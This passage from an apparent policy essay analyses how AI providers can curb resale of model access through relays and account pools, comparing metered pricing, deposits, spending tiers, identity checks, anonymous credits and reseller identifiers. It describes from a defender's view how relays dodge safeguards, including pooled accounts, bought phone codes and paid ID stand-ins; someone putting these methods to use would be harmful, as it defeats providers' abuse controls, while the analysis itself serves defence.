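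People who want a predictable bill lose out. *Paying too much and being happy about it* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) found that many customers choose a flat rate even when paying by use would be cheaper. *Flat-Rate versus Pay-per-Use Pricing* (Skiera and Lambrecht, 2005), a presentation of the research, gives figures for 10,882 customers of an internet provider that offered a small plan, a medium plan and an unlimited one. Over three months, 28% of customers on the unlimited plan and 48% of those on the medium plan would have paid less on a smaller plan. Fewer than 9% of customers on either limited plan would have saved by moving to a larger one. Those who had chosen too large a plan paid about twice what the cheapest plan would have cost them.

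Some of this overpayment was a mistake, since it was more common among customers who overestimated how much they would use in their busiest month. A survey of the same provider's customers found that people also overpaid because they wanted to avoid bills that vary and enjoyed the internet more when their use wasn't metered. The effort of comparing plans made no clear difference.

These were broadband customers two decades ago, but an AI agent's usage is probably harder to predict than a month of browsing, which should make a fixed bill more valuable. Switching to metered prices is also risky for the provider. *Managing your Customer's Tariff Choice* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2014) reports that customers are much more likely to leave if their plan is too small for them, but not if it is too big.

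Poorer users can gain or lose from metering. Someone who needs $3 worth of tokens a month saves $17 a month if pure per-token billing replaces a $20 subscription. A student who needs $5 worth in ten months of the year and $60 worth in each of the two exam months would pay $170 a year instead of $240. But the student would have to pay $60 in each exam month, and may stop using the model when it would help most. A plan like Copilot's, with a minimum fee and metered use above it, helps neither of them much.

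### How metering can create customers for relays

The main objection to metering is that it makes relays' discounts more attractive. Someone who pays $200 for usage worth $3,000 at list price has no reason to buy from a relay that charges 30% of list price, because the same usage would cost $900. Even at 10%, it would cost $300. If the provider limits included usage to the value of the fee and charges list price for the rest, the same person would pay $3,000, and the relay charging 30% would save them $2,100.

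That person may then switch from an account in their own name to one in an account pool. The provider can no longer identify this honest customer, whose ordinary traffic makes the relay's other customers harder to notice.

The shift is probably smaller than the price difference suggests. Some people who use $3,000 worth of tokens when extra use is free would use less if they had to pay for it. If someone cuts back to $600 worth, the relay saves them $420, which may not be worth the risk of getting a different model or having their code copied.

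Relays would also lose their supply of cheap subscriptions. They could still use free credits, stolen keys and stolen cards, but those sources are limited. The key stolen from METR supplied $600,000 worth of usage, which would last 200 people one month if each used $3,000 worth. If thousands of heavy users sought a discount, relays would have to raise their prices or substitute weaker models. But if rival providers didn't meter too, relays could offer those providers' models instead.

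Metering therefore probably shrinks the resale market but makes a larger share of it depend on theft. Comparing relay prices and traffic before and after GitHub's change in June 2026 would help test this.

### Metered overage with a budget

As a compromise, a provider can keep a flat allowance and charge list price for usage beyond it. Resellers earn nothing on the extra usage, but the allowance is as profitable to resell as before, so their total profit depends on its size. Anthropic also alerts subscribers as they approach the monthly cap they have set, which helps them avoid a large bill after a busy week.

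The budget belongs to the account, however, so it doesn't tell the holder or the provider who spent the money.

### A separate price for automated use

A relay has to automate its requests, so a provider could keep the flat fee for requests that people type and charge list price for automated ones. Anthropic announced a version of this plan in May 2026 and paused it in June. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, interactive use would keep its existing limits, while automated use would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, billed at API rates.

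This change would have cut the automated usage available to a relay on the $200 plan from as much as $8,000 a month to $200. Instead, subscribers now get API credits on top of the old allowance.

The design also hurts honest people who run their own agents. It requires the provider to distinguish software from a person, which relay operators would try to prevent. Even honest use is hard to classify, because a programmer may type one instruction and leave Claude Code working for hours.

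A provider could avoid the classification by including a fixed number of model requests a day, whatever software sends them, and charging list price for the rest. It would then no longer need to guess who or what was sending the requests. The number would have to be high enough for someone who works with a coding agent all day, so resellers would still have something to sell.

### Business seats with logs

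Business seats give each employee a separate login, so the employer can deal with one person's misuse without cutting off the rest. Budgets help prevent people from sharing a seat. Anthropic lets owners of some business plans set spending limits by seat type or by member, and GitHub's budgets for individual users cover both the included credit and any extra spending.

Logs matter too, because without them an employer has to rely on the provider's account of what its staff did. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists audit logs for its Enterprise plans but not for Team, its smaller business plan. According to ChangeRadar's price-tracking page *Claude · Anthropic*, a Team seat cost $25 or $125 a month in August 2026, while an Enterprise seat cost $20 plus all usage at API rates.

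Suppose a firm has five employees who each use $200 worth of tokens a month. Five Enterprise seats would cost $1,100, while five Team seats would cost $125 if their allowance is large enough. The firm would pay nearly nine times as much to get logs. Yet logs are needed more on Team seats because, unlike Enterprise seats, they include cheap usage that can be resold. Logs are presumably cheap to provide, so Anthropic could improve accountability by including them with every business seat.

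Team's API credits have a similar weakness. Anthropic pools the credits for all seats into one balance of up to $500 a month, and anyone with an API key in the linked organisation can spend it. Separate keys and limits for each employee would make misuse easier to trace.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Under any of these designs, a customer who loses an account for misbehaving can open another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free new identities affect cooperation.

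In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

If players can't change their names, cooperation is easy to maintain, because the others punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a player can cheat and then return as a newcomer under a new name. The only remedy is to treat newcomers badly enough that starting again isn't worth it. Newcomers have to cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues".

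Distrust doesn't have to be total. If 10% of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round is

1 − a ÷ (2 − a)

where a is the share of players who leave each round. That gives about 0.95 at 10% turnover and 0.86 at 25%, compared with 1 if names were permanent. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better while names are free. Honest newcomers pay for what dishonest ones could do.

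One alternative is to charge for each new name. This works well if everyone values money equally, but not if some players are much richer. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given fee hurts poor players 100 times as much as rich ones. Players stay for ten rounds on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10, and cheating once gains 1 more. A fee would have to be at least 100 to deter a rich player, but a poor player would pay at most 10 to join.

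AI providers face the same difficulty. A $30 identity cost might keep a student out but would hardly deter a company that wants to copy a model.

The other alternative is an identifier that people can't replace. A trusted body checks each person's identity and approves one pseudonym for them on each service. With a cryptographic signature, it can approve the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone might sign the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. A banned user can't get a second approved pseudonym, and the service doesn't learn who they are. This protects privacy and doesn't price out the poor, but it depends on reliable identity checks, and a user could still sell their pseudonym.

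The model explains why a provider that makes new accounts easy to open has to restrict what those accounts can do. It doesn't match AI services exactly, because its players can all see who cheated, whereas providers miss a lot of misuse.

### Spending limits that rise with payment history

Spending limits on APIs are a common form of dues. The table compares Google's rules with those in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

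| Provider | Monthly limit for a new paying customer | Highest published limit | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 | $200,000 | $500 in total purchases |
| Google | $250 | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $1,000 in payments and 30 days |
| Anthropic | $500, or less while it evaluates the account | $200,000 | Usage history and good standing |

OpenAI's rule works like a modest entry fee, so it does little to stop anyone with money. Google makes customers wait as well as pay. Anthropic's customers can't buy a higher limit, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but they can request one once they use half of their current limit.

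These limits are most effective against people who pay with stolen cards, and much less effective against those who spread their usage across many accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February involved an estimated $134 worth of usage per account, which is below all of the first limits in the table.

Spending and waiting requirements can hold back honest newcomers. OpenAI's highest tier used to require $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait. In *Request for Tier 5 API Access for Load Testing and Production Deployment*, Oleksii wanted to test a product before launch but could add only $86 at a time, so reaching $1,000 would have taken 12 payments. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reported that Google has since lowered the spending needed to move up a tier and made upgrades automatic.

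Friedman and Resnick's result suggests that starting newcomers on a low limit is more wasteful than charging them a fee, because somebody receives the fee, while nobody gains from the work that a start-up couldn't do. A provider should therefore set the first limit above what most honest newcomers need. A $500 limit would be at least twice the $150 to $250 a month that Anthropic gives as the average for a developer using its coding tool.

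A good record also makes an account worth buying or stealing. Anthropic limits how quickly an organisation's use of a model can grow from its recent peak, which slows a new owner. But that limit can rise every minute, so the delay is short unless Anthropic also reviews sudden changes.

Flat plans can use the same principle. Anthropic, for example, keeps the five-hour limit on unverified Ultra accounts. According to *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026), a phone check at checkout doesn't lift the limit, and Anthropic hasn't said how long verification takes. This uncertainty makes it harder for resellers to plan, but it has the same effect on honest subscribers.

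### Free access to less capable models

Providers can also start newcomers on weaker models, as Anthropic does with free users. Anthropic similarly includes Opus in the $20 Pro subscription but requires subscribers to buy usage credits at API rates for Fable, so pooling $20 accounts doesn't provide cheap access to Fable.

The design doesn't help identify who is behind a free account. Honest users who can't pay may lose some privacy as well as access to the best models. For example, Google can use prompts and answers from the free tier of the Gemini API to improve its products.

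### Refundable deposits

A deposit that customers lose if they break the rules is fairer than a fee, because honest customers eventually get their money back. Friedman and Resnick mentioned deposits only in a footnote. They preferred fees because a deposit needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, and internet users often distrusted such authorities. AI providers already make such decisions when they ban users.

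A reseller on the $200 plan with usage worth $3,000 takes in $450 if the account lasts 15 days and its usage sells at 30% of list price. That leaves $250 after the fee, so forfeiting a deposit of more than $250 would turn the profit into a loss. If the plan can supply $8,000 worth of usage, the deposit would have to exceed $1,000.

At 5% interest, a $250 deposit held for a year costs an honest customer $12.50. That is a small sum for a company, but many individuals don't have $250 to spare. Deposits also don't deter a thief who pays with a stolen card, and a good customer whose login is stolen can lose the deposit because of the thief's misuse.

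The provider shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from mistaken bans. It could give the money to charity and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

### Anonymous credits backed by a deposit

A deposit could also give customers something to lose without revealing who they are. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose prepaid API credits that work in four steps.

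1. The customer creates a secret number and pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The contract adds a code derived from the secret to a public list.
2. Each request uses a numbered ticket and sets aside the most that the request could cost. The customer attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, it shows that the sender is somebody on the list and has enough credit.
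3. The provider answers the request and signs a refund for whatever the request didn't use. The customer adds the refund to their credit.
4. If a customer uses one ticket for two different requests, the provider can combine them to work out the secret. Anyone who has the secret can claim the deposit.

With a $100 deposit and a maximum cost of 50 cents per request, a customer could send 200 requests before counting refunds. If requests actually cost 20 cents each, refunds raise the total to 498.

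The fourth step works because each ticket defines a line that crosses the vertical axis at the customer's secret, and each request made with that ticket reveals one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one point reveals nothing about the secret, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret.

This guarantees payment but doesn't deal with misuse, so Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the provider can have the contract destroy if a request breaks its rules. The provider alone decides whether that happened, but it can't keep the money. The contract publicly records each destroyed deposit, so outsiders can count them. They can't judge whether the provider was right to destroy a deposit unless it publishes its evidence, which is optional.

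Crapis and Buterin don't describe an appeal process. In a reply to the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that anonymous customers can't dispute a refund without revealing who they are. Someone contesting a forfeited deposit would have the same problem. Crapis and Buterin also don't explain how the contract would find the right deposit to destroy, since a valid request is designed not to identify one.

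Because customers pay list price, reselling at a discount earns nothing. Some people who now use relays for privacy could buy directly instead. But the proposal prevents the provider from linking one request to another, which ends account-level monitoring. The provider couldn't tell, for example, that forty questions about hospital routers came from the same user. One supporter considered it an advantage that the provider couldn't link someone's question about a local restaurant to their later question about overthrowing the Iranian government.

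Customers might not get complete privacy in return. The engineer warned that the length and timing of answers could let a provider link requests anyway. According to another reply in *ZK API Usage Credits*, the payment into the contract is public, and observers may be able to trace it to a person through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. A developer who built a demonstration left out the anonymous forfeiture because it would make the system slower and more complicated.

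Anonymous credits could suit cheaper models, where running a classifier on each request may be enough. They are a poor fit for the most capable models, because Anthropic wants to compare 30 days of requests to those models, even when the requests come from banks.

### Combinations for three products

A consumer chatbot should have a small free allowance on cheaper models and a flat monthly fee for more, with no deposit. The provider can cap usage low enough to discourage resale without inconveniencing most users. If accounts on a $20 plan last 15 days, resale at 30% of list price stops being profitable when the cap is about $133 a month. That cap covers nearly 160 short questions a day to Fable 5.2, at 2.8 cents each. Long conversations and files would use it up faster, but it would still be generous for most people who only chat. Background agents such as Dots would exceed the cap, so they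 should draw on a separate metered budget that the customer sets.

A coding agent needs a larger allowance, because strict metering could drive its heaviest users to relays. A $200 plan could include $2,000 worth of usage and take 30% off anything beyond that, a discount Anthropic has offered on extra usage bought in advance. Someone who needs $3,000 worth would pay $900 ($200 for the plan and $700 for the extra usage), the same as a relay would charge at 30% of list price. If identity checks cost a reseller $100 per new account and each account lasts 15 days, the reseller only breaks even at that price. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that serving this user costs Anthropic about $375, so the provider would still make money. Companies should get a seat for each employee, with logs included.

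The drawback is that $2,000 is only a quarter of what SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic's plan can supply now. A provider that made this change before its rivals would have to attract heavy users with something other than price.

A developer API should charge list price in advance, with a hard spending limit that the customer sets. The provider's limit should start at around $500 and rise with both payments and time, so that customers don't earn trust through spending alone. Customers who can't wait, such as a start-up with a launch date, could pay a refundable deposit to get a higher limit sooner. Sign-up credits should be small or arrive in stages. OpenAI advises developers to limit how much each of their users can do and to review those who exceed the limit. Providers could require this of customers who offer the strongest models to the public.

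### The designs compared

| Design | Does resale pay? | Does each account stand for one answerable party? | What does it cost honest users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included usage equal to the fee | Not below list price | Usually, because sharing saves little | Heavy users pay far more, and bills vary |
| Flat plan with a hard cap | Yes, unless the cap is only a few times the fee | Only if the holder keeps the login private | Work stops at the cap |
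| Metered overage with a user-set budget | Not on the extra usage, but the allowance can still pay | Slightly more often, because guests can run up charges | Heavy users pay more or stop work |
| Separate price for automated use | Not if the provider can recognise automation | Fewer relays, but friends can still share | People who run their own agents pay more |
| Business seats with logs | Not on metered seats | Yes, if the business is genuine | Small firms may pay much more to get logs |
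| Limits that rise with payment history | Mainly with stolen cards, and less on new accounts | More likely over time, unless the account changes hands | Newcomers wait for higher limits |
| Free access to less capable models | A little, if identities are cheap | No | People who can't pay don't get the best models |
| Refundable deposit | Less, if bans are quick and the deposit is large | Not necessarily, but the holder has more to lose | Ties up money and puts it at risk from mistakes |
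| Anonymous credits backed by a deposit | Not below list price | No, because the provider can't link requests | Puts a deposit at risk with no clear way to appeal |

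## Checking identities and setting rules for resellers

Most of these designs work better when it is hard to open a second account. Providers make it harder mainly through identity checks, but each check proves less than its name suggests.

### What each check proves

| Check | What it adds to identity cost | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | About 2 cents in 2013 | That the person has only one address |
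| Code sent to a phone | 8 cents to $4.93 in 2024–25, depending on the country | That the phone's owner will use the account |
| Payment card | Little, if the card is stolen or virtual | Whose card it is |
| Passkey | Some manual work, and the price of a device if the provider insists on hardware | Who the person is |
| Company registration | A fee and paperwork | That the company does any business |
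| Government ID with a live selfie | Perhaps $30 | That the person in the photo will use the account |

A code sent to a phone shows only that someone could receive messages at that number when they signed up. In a study of Google accounts opened for abuse, the account holders typically had access to each number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users.

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic secret stored on a person's device or in their password manager. Okta hasn't yet seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, and argues that they make bulk registration uneconomic. But Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters have little reason to find ways around passkeys while most services don't require them. One device can also hold passkeys for several accounts. Passkeys are better at protecting an honest customer's account from theft than at limiting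 each person to one account.

A registration number proves only that a company is registered, so in *Identity verification on Claude* Anthropic asks an organisation for photo ID from whoever applies on its behalf, as well as its legal name, address and registration number. If the company turns out to be a shell, Anthropic still has the name of the person who applied.

### Measuring a check by the price of an account

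Merchants who open accounts in bulk compete with one another, so the price of a new account should settle a little above the cost of opening it. A provider can use that price to estimate how much work its checks create for these merchants.

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues describe buying 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without, so email confirmation added less than 2 cents to the price of each account.

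The same paper puts phone-verified Facebook and Google accounts at up to 150 times the price of unverified Twitter accounts. That figure seems to compare the most expensive Facebook accounts with the cheapest Twitter ones. Merchants asked $0.10 for a Facebook account without phone verification and $0.45 to $1.50 for one with it, or 4.5 to 15 times as much. These were asking prices, because the researchers didn't have permission to buy Facebook accounts and test them.

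Account prices can also stay flat when a provider's defences improve. Towards the end of the study, the researchers helped Twitter disable 95% of the accounts these merchants had registered. Prices barely changed, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought right afterwards were suspended on arrival. If an account costs 4 cents and only one in ten works, a working account costs 40 cents, unless the merchant replaces the suspended ones. A provider should therefore divide the price by the share of accounts that work.

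The merchants also kept accounts in stock for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one merchant's accounts were typically 323 days old. A provider that trusted accounts once they were a month old would have trusted about half of the merchants' accounts by the time they were sold. Accounts with a payment history are harder to stockpile, because the merchant has to spend money on each one.

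In a similar study of Google accounts, *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts over ten months and examined 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. According to the conference slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand accounts, and Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 accounts bought within a month.

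During the study, the price of these accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Merchants had found free internet phone numbers that Google accepted, which removed most of the cost the phone check was meant to impose. The price drop was an early warning that the check was failing. In January, Google blocked some of the free numbers and limited others to one account each. Prices then returned to their earlier level, which is good evidence that Google had found the cause.

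More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification code for someone else. According to its *Methodology*, the index's software collects prices from several large vendors and gives more weight to vendors with more codes in stock. The index covers more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, so an AI provider may be able to follow the price of passing its own phone check.

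The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A phone verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. A provider that accepts phone numbers from anywhere gets little benefit from Japan's strict rules, because a fraudster will buy the cheapest number it accepts.

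The researchers also tried to verify American Facebook accounts. Codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%, largely because some vendors use virtual numbers and others physical SIM cards. At the average American price of 26 cents, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a working verification to $1.24 if the vendor gave no refunds.

Demand affects these prices too. In the month before national elections, prices for Telegram verifications rose by an average of 12% and for WhatsApp by 15%, probably because more people wanted fake local accounts. The release of a popular AI model could also raise prices, so a price rise doesn't necessarily mean that a provider's checks have improved.

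Ready-made accounts can cost more than the codes used to open them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that priced accounts on 11 platforms at $2.10 to $40.

### Anthropic's ID checks and paid stand-ins

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that the company expected to do this in a "small number of cases". Anthropic says users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. It accepts only physical documents, and the verification company Persona collects them.

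Selective checks can cost sellers a lot while affecting few honest people, but only if Anthropic picks the right accounts. If passing a check costs a seller $30 and Anthropic checks 5% of accounts at random, the seller's average cost is $1.50 per account. If Anthropic instead uses account history to check half of the accounts in pools and 1% of the others, the average rises to $15, while 99% of honest customers are never checked. If a seller abandons an account instead of paying, the check has the same effect as a ban.

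There is little public evidence of how well Anthropic chooses whom to check. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the check. This is only one case, but Anthropic's rules exclude China.

The $30 figure is also uncertain. It comes from the black market for Worldcoin iris scans, and a matching ID and selfie could cost more or less. At $30, a check would end the resale of Amazon's $100 credits, which bring in only $5 to $15 each. It would do much less to protect a $200 subscription with $3,000 worth of usage, because a reseller charging 30% of list price would still make $670 instead of $700.

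Some sellers use AI to forge documents and faces. Others, according to Qian, send agents to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit real people to complete the identity check for money. Her evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research, so we don't know how common this is. In the earlier study of Google accounts, researchers similarly suspected that short-lived phone numbers from India and Indonesia came from people paid to pass on verification codes.

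Selling a scan of one's face is much riskier than passing on a phone code, partly because people can't change their face as they can a phone number. Qian warns that whoever holds the scan can resell it for use in fraudulent bank accounts, invented employment records or deepfakes. The person scanned may then be accused of crimes they know nothing about and face legal fees higher than what the agent paid them.

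This should affect what a provider does when it catches a stand-in. Banning the account is reasonable, but adding the person's name to a fraud list shared with other companies could shut them out of services they need while the organiser recruits somebody else.

A second check later may work better than a stricter one at sign-up. Only 47% of the Twitter accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought came with the login for the email address used to confirm them, so a buyer couldn't have confirmed the address again for the rest. Similarly, if an AI provider asks for a new selfie when an account's usage changes sharply, a relay has to find the same stand-in again. Honest customers can pass in a few minutes, though some will resent being asked.

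### Stronger checks for riskier capabilities

Providers can save their strictest checks for the capabilities that could do the most harm. OpenAI and Anthropic do this for cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask the same question.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how verification changes what users can get from a model. The standard model refused to write code that exploits a published software flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the code but refused to run it against a live target, and the most permissive model did both. Individuals who want this access must pass a government ID check, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update. People who don't meet the requirements keep ordinary access.

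OpenAI now calls the two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence beyond identity | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations that pay for Claude | A description of their security work | No default limit |
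| Red Team | Organisations on Enterprise or the API | A record of professional security testing, and background checks | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations on Enterprise or the API | Authority to test critical systems, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Both companies also try to keep approved accounts from changing hands. Anthropic limits API keys in the Defense tier to seven days and will stop accepting API keys in that tier on 15 December 2026. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has required physical security keys for its most advanced cyber models since September, which prevents customers from fully automating their use. This makes work harder for defenders, but it also makes an approved account of little use to a relay, because someone must plug in and touch the key.

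The main advantage of checking only the users who ask for special capabilities, rather than everyone, is that mistakes do less harm. Suppose 2% of honest people fail an ID check because of a bad photo or an expired document. If a provider checks all 10 million users, 200,000 honest people lose access to the product. If it checks only the 50,000 who ask for special capabilities, 1,000 honest people are denied those capabilities, and they can still use the ordinary models. The verification company also has to protect 50,000 sets of documents instead of 10 million.

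However, these programmes don't prevent misuse of ordinary models. A lab that wants to copy Claude's answers about data analysis doesn't need cyber access, and neither does a relay that serves students. The programmes also depend on classifiers to identify which requests are dangerous enough to require approval.

They also favour established organisations. A small testing firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team tier needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work, unless it has a recognised accreditation or similar proof. According to an earlier version of the programme's page, Anthropic also considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic can therefore refuse a competent team because of where the team works. Independent researchers can get the lowest tier,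 which is enough for much defensive work.

On balance, matching identity checks to a model's capability is better than checking everyone, provided that the models open to unverified users are safe enough for anyone to use. As those models become more capable, providers will have to either strengthen the safeguards on them or ask more people for ID.

### Privacy, exclusion and personhood credentials

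Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on ID data or share it for marketing, and that Persona stores the images. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, and the company will disclose them when the law requires it. A dissident or journalist may reasonably worry about these legal disclosures, because Anthropic may also hold their conversations.

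Using a contractor doesn't remove the risk of a breach. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers who broke into a customer-service contractor's system may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. Discord had collected the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Deleting ID photos soon after a decision would limit the damage from a breach, but it would make later appeals harder to judge.

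Anthropic's list of acceptable documents excludes digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper IDs. This makes forgery harder, but it shuts out people who have no other ID, such as someone with only a temporary paper ID who is waiting for a replacement licence. Some people who can't or won't show an accepted ID may turn to a relay that doesn't require one.

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose something close to the irreplaceable pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick described. A trusted body, such as a government office, gives each real person one credential, and the holder uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have one. The holder has a different pseudonym on each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms to one another or to the holder's name.

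An AI provider could limit each credential to one account. It could keep a request history for each pseudonym, which it can't do with anonymous API credits, and could ban the pseudonym permanently. Neither would require the provider to hold a passport photo.

But a recruiter who can pay someone to show their face can also pay them for a credential, and the provider would find it harder to notice that the seller lives on another continent. If several organizations issue credentials, one person may be able to get several. Mistaken bans would also be more serious, because an honest person couldn't start again. The provider would therefore need an appeal process that works for people whose names it doesn't know.

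Personhood credentials are therefore best suited to free tiers, where the main aim is to give each person one allowance. They are a poor substitute for Anthropic's checks on security teams, because proving that someone is human doesn't show what work they do.

### How an authorised reseller can keep users accountable

Companies that legitimately resell model access also stand between the provider and the user. The provider can still hold individual users accountable if the reseller discloses what it is doing and passes on enough information to tell its customers apart.

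One way to do this is with OpenAI's safety identifier, a code that the reseller attaches to each request and that stays the same for a given customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code from a scrambled username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. The reseller can still match the code to the customer.

In the earlier example of a relay with 500 customers and ten accounts, one person's 20 flagged requests averaged two per account. If an authorised reseller sent the same traffic with an identifier for each customer, OpenAI would see all 20 flags under one identifier.

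Identifiers also make enforcement more precise. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if an organisation doesn't use them, suspicious activity can lead OpenAI to temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access to certain models. If the organisation does use them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. For serious violations, OpenAI may block an identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one. It tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and it can cut off an organisation whose users keep breaking the rules.

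Vercel and OpenRouter both give developers access to many providers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) says that Vercel passes user identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and keeps the same identifier when a request moves to another provider. That could help providers recognise someone who spreads misuse across several companies, but it also lets them compare what an innocent person asks each of them. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes a similar system. If a developer sends no identifier, all of its users appear to the provider as one user, so one person's misuse can affect them all.

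A provider that relies on identifiers has to trust whoever creates them. A dishonest reseller could give one customer a hundred codes, or a new code for every request. Even an honest reseller may have little information to identify visitors who haven't logged in. OpenAI and Vercel both suggest giving these visitors a temporary session code, but a visitor can get a new code by starting a new session.

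A reseller therefore needs its own identity checks. OpenAI advises developers to make users log in, and says asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces risk further. The reseller also needs to look for customers who are themselves reselling access. Okta notes that illicit services may use legitimate gateways such as OpenRouter, in which case an identifier might identify only the relay rather than the person using it.

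| | Authorised reseller | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider know about the resale? | Yes, and it has agreed | No |
| What can the provider see of each customer? | A stable code, if the reseller sends one | Requests mixed together in an account pool |
| Who checks customers? | The reseller, to an agreed standard | Often nobody |
| What happens after a warning? | The reseller investigates and removes the customer | The operator replaces the account |

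Most of the first column describes good practice, not a universal rule. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them, and a reseller with thin margins may not want to pay for careful checks. If a reseller adds 5% to list price, a customer who spends $20 a month brings in $1, so an identity check that costs $1 uses up the first month's margin. A provider could give resellers a 2% discount on traffic that carries identifiers from logged-in customers, which would cost the provider $20,000 on $1 million of usage. The provider could then audit a sample of the identifiers to confirm that they match real customers.

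The provider should also set deadlines for acting on notices. OpenAI already lets developers route warnings about an identifier directly to their own investigation teams. A contract could require the reseller to suspend the customer within a day, keep the relevant records and report its findings. A reseller that repeatedly misses the deadline should lose access to the strongest models first, so that its honest customers don't lose all access at once.

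Providers restrict resale much more tightly for the riskiest capabilities. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on a customer's behalf if the firms' own staff operate the model and the customer sees only finished work. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell, forward or embed their access, and directs companies with products for outside customers to a separate partner programme.

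### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, AI companies appear to decide for themselves whom to identify. Anthropic asks only some users for ID, and ChatGPT gives some access without a login. A law requiring providers to identify every user would rule out both practices. Anthropic says its ID checks help it meet legal obligations but doesn't name a law.

China does have a general rule requiring providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone or ID number. It is part of the provisions on "deep synthesis", which have been in force since January 2023 and cover generated text. Qian adds that it is illegal in China to offer an AI service without registering it and passing a security assessment. Most relays ignore this, and she says the risk grows with the size of the business.

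The White House memo on distillation, NSTM-4, is dated 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) notes that the memo is addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies and describes campaigns that use coordinated proxy accounts. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo commits the administration to sharing information, coordinating defences and developing best practices. That could help providers share information about account pools, but a memo to agencies can't by itself require a company to check anyone's ID.

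A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of attempts to copy models, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. It targets organisations that copy models, so it would do little about a relay whose customers are students.

The American chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer to regulating remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This gives data centre operators a reason to find out who their large customers are. But a developer in Shanghai who buys a few dollars' worth of Claude's answers through a relay uses very little computing power.

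Laws unrelated to AI can also raise identity costs. In April 2025, the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards to receive verification codes. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of other people, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. Vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

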